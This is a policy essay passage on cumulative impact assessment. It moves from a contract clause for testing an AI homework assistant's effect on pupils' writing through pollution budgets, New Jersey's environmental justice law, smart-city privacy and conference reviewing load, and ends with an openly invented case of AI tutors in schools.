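An education authority that buys a homework assistant could write that power into the contract. It is in the best position to insist on this before it signs, when the provider still wants the sale. Suppose it has 120 similar schools, each with about 100 pupils in the year group it plans to test. The clause could read as follows:

1. Each May for three years, the authority will set a 45-minute essay for pupils aged 13 and 14 at all 120 schools. Pupils will write it without software, and markers will not know which school a pupil attends. The first test will take place before any school receives the assistant.
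2. The authority will choose 60 schools at random to receive the assistant in the September after the first test. The other 60 will wait two years.
3. The limit is a difference of 1.5 marks out of 100 between the average marks of the two groups, in favour of the waiting schools, after adjustment for each school's results in the first test.
4. The authority will publish the results by 31 July each year.
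5. If the difference exceeds the limit, the provider will disable the drafting of whole paragraphs within 30 days. The authority will pay for extra writing lessons from a deposit that the provider makes before the assistant is introduced. If the difference exceeds the limit again the following year, the authority will end the contract.
6. Updates to the assistant will not suspend or restart these duties.
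7. The schools regulator may order either party to comply and may fine a party that does not. If either party misses a deadline, any parent of a pupil at the 120 schools may ask a court to enforce it.

The limit should be low enough to catch a harm that matters without causing constant false alarms. If pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 15, and 5 percent of the variation is between schools, an assistant that did no harm would exceed the limit in about 1 percent of tests. One that lowered marks by 3 on average would exceed it in about 99 percent of tests, but one that lowered them by 0.3 would usually go undetected.

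If a harm took a year to appear on average, about half of it would show up by the second test, eight months after the assistant was introduced, and about four-fifths by the third. Because the action and the deposit are fixed in advance, the provider can't argue in the second year that a correction would be too expensive, and the authority can't quietly decide that 1.5 marks was too strict.

Parents have the right to go to court because the authority, having bought the assistant, may not want to publish a result suggesting that it made a mistake. Parents can use this right to make the authority hold the test and publish the marks, though they can't force it to find harm.

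The clause makes the provider responsible only for the effects of its own assistant. A decline caused by other chatbots that both groups use at home would not show up in the difference between the groups. The authority would see the decline by comparing each year's marks with those from the first test, but it would have no single provider to bill.

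## Assessing all the projects that affect the same thing

If a dozen different products are weakening pupils' writing, a contract with one provider can't stop the decline. The main alternative to reviewing one project at a time is to start with the valued component and work back to everything that affects it. For a salmon river, an authority would take five steps:

1. Choose an indicator, such as the number of salmon that reach their spawning grounds each year.
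2. List everything that lowers that number, including dams, farms and fishing, whoever is responsible.
3. Set a limit on the total loss.
4. Work out how much of the permitted loss existing activities already cause.
5. Divide the remaining room among the applicants, or refuse them all if there is none.

Suppose 100,000 salmon would reach the spawning grounds if people left the river alone, and the authority decides that at least 60,000 must still get there. The permitted loss is then 40,000. If existing dams, farms and anglers already account for 37,000 of that, the authority can approve a dam that would add 2,000 to the loss but not one that would add 5,000. Once the smaller dam opens, the authority would have to reject an identical one upstream, because only 1,000 of the permitted loss remains. The second company could reasonably complain that its dam is no worse than the first, so the authority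 needs a fair way to divide the permitted loss as well as a limit.

### Limits on what a lake can take

American law already uses this method for polluted water. Under the Clean Water Act, a state has to calculate a "total maximum daily load" for each river or lake that fails its quality standards. This is the most of a given pollutant that the water could receive each day and still meet the standards. The state then divides it up:

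total load = permitted sources + diffuse sources + safety margin

The permitted sources are mostly pipes from factories and sewage works. The diffuse sources include run-off from farms and whatever reaches the water naturally. The margin allows for errors in the calculation.

Suppose a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. Factories and sewage works release 50, farms and natural sources add 45, and the state reserves 10 as a safety margin, which makes 105. A company wants to open a factory that would release another 2. A reviewer who looked only at the factory might call 2 percent of the lake's limit insignificant. Under the total limit, the factory can't open until somebody cuts 7 kilograms a day. The company might pay the sewage works to install better filters, which could be much cheaper than cleaning up its own waste.

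The method is weaker when the state can't enforce every share. The state can write a factory's share into its permit, but the Clean Water Act exempts most farm run-off from federal permits. If the farms release more than their share, the lake will still fail its water quality standard even if every factory obeys its permit.

### Assessing a plan or a region

A strategic assessment covers a whole plan or programme, such as a government's plan for hydropower, before anyone applies to build a particular dam. A regional assessment covers all the development in one area. Either can take place early enough for assessors to consider how many dams a river can support and where they would do the least damage.

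Christofi (2023), in *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*, explains how the European Union's version works. A public authority preparing certain kinds of plan must describe the current state of the environment, the plan's likely effects (including cumulative ones) and the reasonable alternatives. It must also consult the public and other authorities with environmental duties, which may hold data that a private company could not get. Where figures are missing, assessors can use scenarios, such as asking what would happen to a river with five, ten or twenty more dams.

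The assessment only weakly constrains later decisions. The authority has to take it into account when adopting the plan, but the EU directive doesn't require the authority to set a limit or keep within one. If the assessors find that the river can support five more dams, the authority can still plan for eight, provided it has considered the finding. A river basin may also cross several districts, in which case no single authority has to act on the total. Christofi also cites research that found authorities were short of data and expertise, though a private developer would probably have even less of both.

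There is less evidence about the results of these wider assessments than about project reviews, and the best I can offer is testimony from practitioners. The National Academies' *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2025) summarises a workshop at which Shirlee Tan, who works for the public health department in Seattle, discussed attempts at them by American state and local governments. In Tan's experience there have been many attempts, but they tend to run into barriers before anyone fully carries them out.

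At the same workshop, William Boyd of the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that cumulative assessment could make things worse if agencies added it to their existing work. Federal regulators have taken decades to assess the risks of some prominent chemicals, such as formaldehyde, and people remain exposed in the meantime. Boyd would prefer simple triggers, so that a known type of hazard leads to some action before anyone finishes a detailed study.

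A regional study is therefore likely to matter most when it produces a figure and the law sets consequences for projects that exceed it. New Jersey has gone further toward this than most places.

### New Jersey's law on overburdened communities

The New Jersey Legislature passed *NJ S232* (2020) to stop polluting facilities from accumulating in the same neighbourhoods. The law defines an overburdened community as a small census area where at least 35 percent of households have low incomes, at least 40 percent of residents identify as members of a minority or a state-recognised tribe, or at least 40 percent of households have limited English. It covers eight types of facility, including major sources of air pollution, landfills and scrap metal yards.

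A company that wants to open or expand such a facility in an overburdened community must describe both the burdens residents already bear and the ones it would add. NJDEP's *Environmental Justice Law & Regulations* (2025), a presentation by the state's environmental protection department, lists 26 of these "stressors", ranging from fine particles and lorry traffic to unemployment and a lack of trees. The company must also hold a public hearing in the community and answer every comment in writing.

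The department then decides whether the facility would add to a cumulative burden higher than other communities in the state or county bear. If so, it must refuse a permit for a new facility, unless the facility would serve a compelling public interest in that community. The department can only impose conditions on an expansion or the renewal of a major air pollution permit. An earlier version of the bill would have required it to refuse expansions as well.

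Under the law, existing pollution counts against the next applicant, and a finding of too much harm normally leads to a refusal. This closes two gaps that let harm build up under project reviews. The law could affect many applications, since Perry, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Environmental Justice Action Plan* that about 85 percent of the state's overburdened communities already bear disproportionate stressors.

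Its limit, though, is based on how communities compare with each other, not on a fixed amount of pollution. If the air became 10 percent dirtier everywhere in the state, no community's position relative to the others would change. A company could move its incinerator to a wealthier town, leaving total emissions the same. The move may still be an improvement, because it is fairer and because a second incinerator may do more damage to people who already live beside one. But unlike a limit on total emissions, it wouldn't reduce a harm spread across the whole state.

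The stressors also have no common unit. A simple count would give a shortage of trees the same weight as cancer risk from diesel fumes.

The first major test of the law was in the Ironbound, an industrial district of Newark. A sewage works there lost power during Superstorm Sandy in 2012 and released 840 million gallons of raw sewage (Parry, *New Jersey to allow power plant hotly fought by Newark residents*). Its operator wanted to build a $180 million backup power plant. The state agreed, on condition that the operator took steps, such as installing solar panels and batteries, to reduce pollution from the whole site.

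If the conditions work, this is how a pollution budget should operate, because the operator can add a new source only by cutting emissions elsewhere. Many residents were not persuaded. The plant would be the district's fourth, according to Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey’s Tough Environmental Justice Law*. A community group challenged the permit, and by March 2026 two judges had halted construction while the cases continued.

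Inside Climate News also quotes a business association that blames the rules for "a chilling effect". The law is partly doing what its supporters wanted if companies have stopped proposing incinerators in places like the Ironbound, but it is doing more harm than it should if they have stopped proposing useful recycling plants anywhere in the state. A count of refused permits wouldn't show which has happened, because it would leave out projects that companies dropped before applying. Researchers would need to compare pollution and investment in overburdened communities with those in similar places just outside the law's definition of overburdened.

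The law's exact reach is still in dispute. A state appeals court unanimously upheld the department's rules in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *NJ Environmental Justice Rules Survive Industry Challenge*, 2026), but the state's highest court agreed in July to review parts of them (Antzoulis, *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, 2026). One question is whether a scrapyard that has operated for decades without a required approval counts as "new". If it does, the department may have to refuse its permit instead of imposing conditions. The rules remain in force while the court decides.

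### General rules, caps and charges

Some people think no form of review is the right tool for diffuse harm. One alternative is to charge for the harm. In the earlier example, a power station would be worth $1 million to five firms and cost a million neighbours $2 each. If the firms had to pay $2 million for the smoke, they would drop the plan, even if no neighbour ever heard of it. If the power station were worth $3 million to them, they would build it and pay. The same charge per tonne of smoke would apply to a plant a hundredth of the size, so nobody could escape it by staying under a significance threshold. Another alternative is a cap, where the government fixes the total amount of smoke and companies buy or receive shares of it.

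Good evidence shows that general rules can reduce diffuse and delayed harm on a large scale. The economist Janet Currie described several examples at the National Academies workshop. In one study, researchers compared Americans who were affected in early childhood by the Clean Air Act's pollution cuts with those who were not. Those who breathed cleaner air were more likely to be working, and earning an average wage, at around age 30. In another study, Currie and colleagues found that Black Americans' extra exposure to fine particles shrank between 2000 and 2015, and that stronger enforcement of the Clean Air Act explained more than 60 percent of the change.

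None of these studies compared rules with reviews, so they don't show that rules work better. But the rule slightly raised the later wages of people who were infants at the time, an effect that a review of one factory could hardly have predicted.

Someone still has to estimate the harm to set a charge or a cap, but they can do it once for all factories, with a large budget, instead of leaving each applicant to do it again. A cap on the total can't prevent the remaining pollution from being concentrated in one place. Companies could meet a statewide cap by closing plants in the suburbs and keeping the ones in the Ironbound, so a cap and New Jersey's law would complement each other.

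In *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning to argue for a much slimmer EIA. They cite figures showing that American impact statements averaged 700 pages, although the rules generally allowed 150, and that those for British offshore wind farms averaged almost 10,000 pages in 2013. Few decision-makers can read that much, and those who already have a strong opinion tend to pick out the evidence that supports it.

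Under the proposal, the report would leave out any effect that a specialist agency already controls through licences. EU countries, for instance, have agencies that decide how much waste a company may discharge into a river. Each licence would depend on how much the river can carry now and in future, and the agency could tighten the licence as other projects arrived. Developers would also pay a yearly charge for each valued component within the review's scope, for as long as the effect needed managing. This would fund monitoring and a shared public database.

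Bond and colleagues call the idea conceptual, restrict it to rich countries with a record of enforcing environmental law, and expect developers to resist the cost. I think they are right to give up on controlling cumulative harm through long reports, because an agency that can tighten everyone's licence has a power that no report provides.

A developer would not pay the charge for an effect that the authority agreed to leave out of scope, and the authority would no longer have to monitor that effect. Bond and colleagues want both to have this incentive to leave effects out, because fear of lawsuits currently leads them to include too much. But if each of the 20 dam companies persuaded the authority that its own loss of salmon was too small to include, nobody would pay for the combined loss. A charge for every salmon lost, starting with the first, would avoid this.

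The proposal also depends on limits that exist for water and air but not for most things AI might affect. For example, no agency limits how much AI can reduce pupils' ability to write, so if reviewers left that effect out of their reports to save space, nothing else would protect pupils from it.

### Privacy in a city full of sensors

Christofi's main proposal is to apply strategic assessment to "smart cities", which use sensors and software to run public services. Such cities rarely follow a single plan. Christofi cites a researcher who found 321 initiatives in Amsterdam, run by many organisations without a central strategy from the municipality.

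In the Belgian city of Leuven, one project records people's activity to study how they exercise. In another, street lights can respond to noise at night by dimming or by asking passers-by to let residents sleep. European human rights law allows a public body to restrict a right such as privacy if the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and each of these projects might pass that test. But someone who walks across a city with 50 such projects may be under observation nearly all the way. Christofi argues that several restrictions could be disproportionate together even if each is proportionate on its own.

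The usual safeguards are poorly suited to detecting the combined effects of several projects. An organisation doing a data protection impact assessment has no explicit duty to consider other organisations' projects. Courts concentrate on the facts in front of them. For example, in a 2020 case about police use of facial recognition, the English Court of Appeal declined to consider hypothetical later uses of the technology.

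Christofi therefore wants one authority, probably the municipality, to assess the city's whole strategy. The authority would list the existing projects, publish the assessments their owners have already done, ask residents how the technology affects them, and plan how to reduce the combined effects. Some of this has begun. Amsterdam requires organisations to report any device that collects data in public spaces, and researchers in Brussels have taken residents on walks past the sensors to hear their views.

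The plan is modest enough to be practical, but it has no equivalent of the lake's 100 kilograms, because the privacy lost to a camera and to a noise meter can't be added into a total. A city could use a substitute, such as the share of ordinary journeys that a person can make without being identifiable in anyone's records. If the minimum were 50 percent and the share had fallen to 52, the next project would have to avoid the routes where people still can't be identified, or replace an older project. This share would leave out other parts of privacy, such as what the owners do with the data, but it would give assessors something to measure.

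### Reviewers' time at a computer science conference

A scientific conference depends on the time of the experts who check its papers, a shared resource that is much easier to count. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, used to receive about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for its 2027 edition had 1,665. The programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

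If each paper needs three five-hour reviews, one more paper takes only 15 hours of the community's time and may gain its author a career, but 865 more take almost 13,000 hours. No single author caused the shortage of reviewing time, just as no single traveller closed Ithaca's railway.

The committee limited each author to five submissions but didn't limit the total. If 1,665 people each submit one paper, nobody comes near the limit and the reviewers still have twice as much work as before. The list passed 1,600 with the limit in place, although it might have been longer without it. To keep the load at 800 papers, the committee would have to cap the total and then allocate the places, perhaps by lottery or by allowing each author fewer submissions.

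Other parts of the policy add a burden to each submission, much as a charge would. Each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Making the video takes an honest author a few hours, and takes longer for someone who would first have to understand the paper. Unlike a flat limit, these requirements discourage the least valuable submissions most.

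The committee also allows reviewers to use AI, which could expand reviewing capacity instead of rationing it. If AI halved the time needed for a sound review, the experts could review about 1,600 papers in the hours they once spent on 800. A river has no similar way to carry more phosphorus. Before setting a limit on an effect of AI, it therefore makes sense to ask whether people could expand the resource that is running short.

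### An invented case of AI tutors in schools

This case and its numbers are invented. A region has 600 schools, each with 100 pupils in the year group that takes an important exam, or 60,000 in total. The pupils use AI tutors for different subjects and tasks. The valued component is how well they do without help, and the indicator is their score in a yearly test taken without software.

The education authority sets a limit of 0.05 standard deviations on the fall in the average score. Each tool costs a regular user 0.005, a tenth of the limit, so every one of them passes a review on its own. But the average pupil regularly uses twelve:

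12 × 0.005 = 0.06

The combined effect of the twelve tools exceeds the limit. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is one standard deviation below the average, the limit would allow about 740 more pupils to fail the test each year. With all twelve tools, about 900 more would fail.

The 0.05 figure is not a natural threshold, unlike the depth at which a stream becomes too shallow for fish. A panel of parents, pupils and teachers could therefore choose the figure once they knew how many extra pupils would fail.

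**The data.** No single organisation could collect everything the authority needs.

| What the authority needs | Who could collect it |
|---|---|
| A list of the tools in each school | Schools |
| Hours of use for each tool | Providers, as a condition of sale |
| Use of other tools at home | A yearly anonymous survey of pupils |
| Scores without software | The exam board |
| Scores of similar pupils without the tools | The authority, by introducing the tools in half the schools a year early |
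| The link between use and scores | A statistics office that can match records while protecting privacy |

Linking records in this way is realistic. Currie told the National Academies workshop about a study in Rhode Island that linked children's blood tests for lead with their school records. After the state introduced a programme to reduce lead exposure, the children's health and school results both improved.

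The authority could not measure the 0.005 for each tool directly. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need 640,000 pupils in each group, more than ten times as many as the region has. The authority could measure the combined effect much more easily and then divide it among the tools according to hours of use. This would be unfair to a provider whose tutor did no harm, so the authority should let providers submit better evidence, such as results from an unaided exam like the one in the Turkish experiment.

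At 0.005 per tool, the limit allows an average of ten tools per pupil. The authority could keep the ten that schools bought first, but that would protect old products from better new ones. It could ask every provider to cut its tool's harm by a sixth, to about 0.0042, but that would be wasteful if some could do it cheaply and others could not.

I would give each school a budget of 0.05 per pupil and let it choose which tools to use, because teachers know which ones their pupils would miss least. If a provider halved the harm from its tutor, the tutor would use half as much of a school's budget, which would be a selling point. The budget has to apply to estimated harm, not the number of products, because otherwise a provider could combine six tutors in one app and call it a single tool.

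A benefit to the same valued component should count towards the total. Suppose a thirteenth tutoring tool makes pupils practise and raises their unaided scores by 0.01. Adding it would reduce the total loss from 0.06 to 0.05, so the region could keep the other twelve. A simple cap of ten tools would have excluded it.

Other benefits, such as saving teachers' time, should influence which tools get a share of the limit but not how large the limit is. Otherwise each provider could argue that its benefits justify a small exception, and the exceptions would add up. In a similar ruling on pollution, quoted by ESG Dive, New Jersey's appeals court said that neither the department nor applicants may "trade fewer pollution reductions for more jobs". If the tools' other benefits turn out to be very large, the authority can raise the limit openly for everyone.

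The tools' combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. If all twelve replaced the same weekly hour of practice, removing two would restore none of it, because the other ten would still replace it. Or pupils might keep their skills as long as one subject remained free of AI, in which case most of the harm would come from the last tool added. The authority should therefore measure the total effect again after making a change, instead of relying on the sum.

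A limit on the average also wouldn't protect heavy users. If half the pupils used no tools and half used twenty, the average would be ten and the region would pass, but each heavy user would lose 0.10. A separate limit for the heaviest users would deal with this.

The measurement is uncertain. If 300 schools had the tools and 300 did not, and 5 percent of the variation in scores was between schools, the estimate of the total would have a standard error of about 0.02. With a true loss of 0.06, the estimate would exceed the limit in only about 69 percent of trials, and with a true loss of 0.04, it would still exceed the limit in about 31 percent. Four regions of this size could halve the error by combining their results. Even then, the authority would have to decide in advance whether to act on its best estimate or wait for stronger evidence.

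Pupils may also replace a tool that their school removes with a worse one at home. If the home tools already lower their unaided scores by more than 0.05, the schools couldn't meet the limit even by removing every tool they had bought. The authority may also have chosen the wrong valued component. If adults in ten years never need to write without AI, a small fall in unaided scores might not matter, and the limit would deprive pupils of useful tutors for no benefit. The authority should reconsider the indicator every few years, but not in a year when a tool has failed.

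A general rule, such as requiring every school to add an hour a week of writing without software, might avoid many of these problems. If the extra hour raised unaided scores by 0.02, the total loss would fall to 0.04, which is within the limit, and the region could keep all twelve tools. The rule would also help pupils who use tools the authority does not know about. But it would take an hour from another subject, and the authority would still need the yearly test to find out whether one hour was enough.
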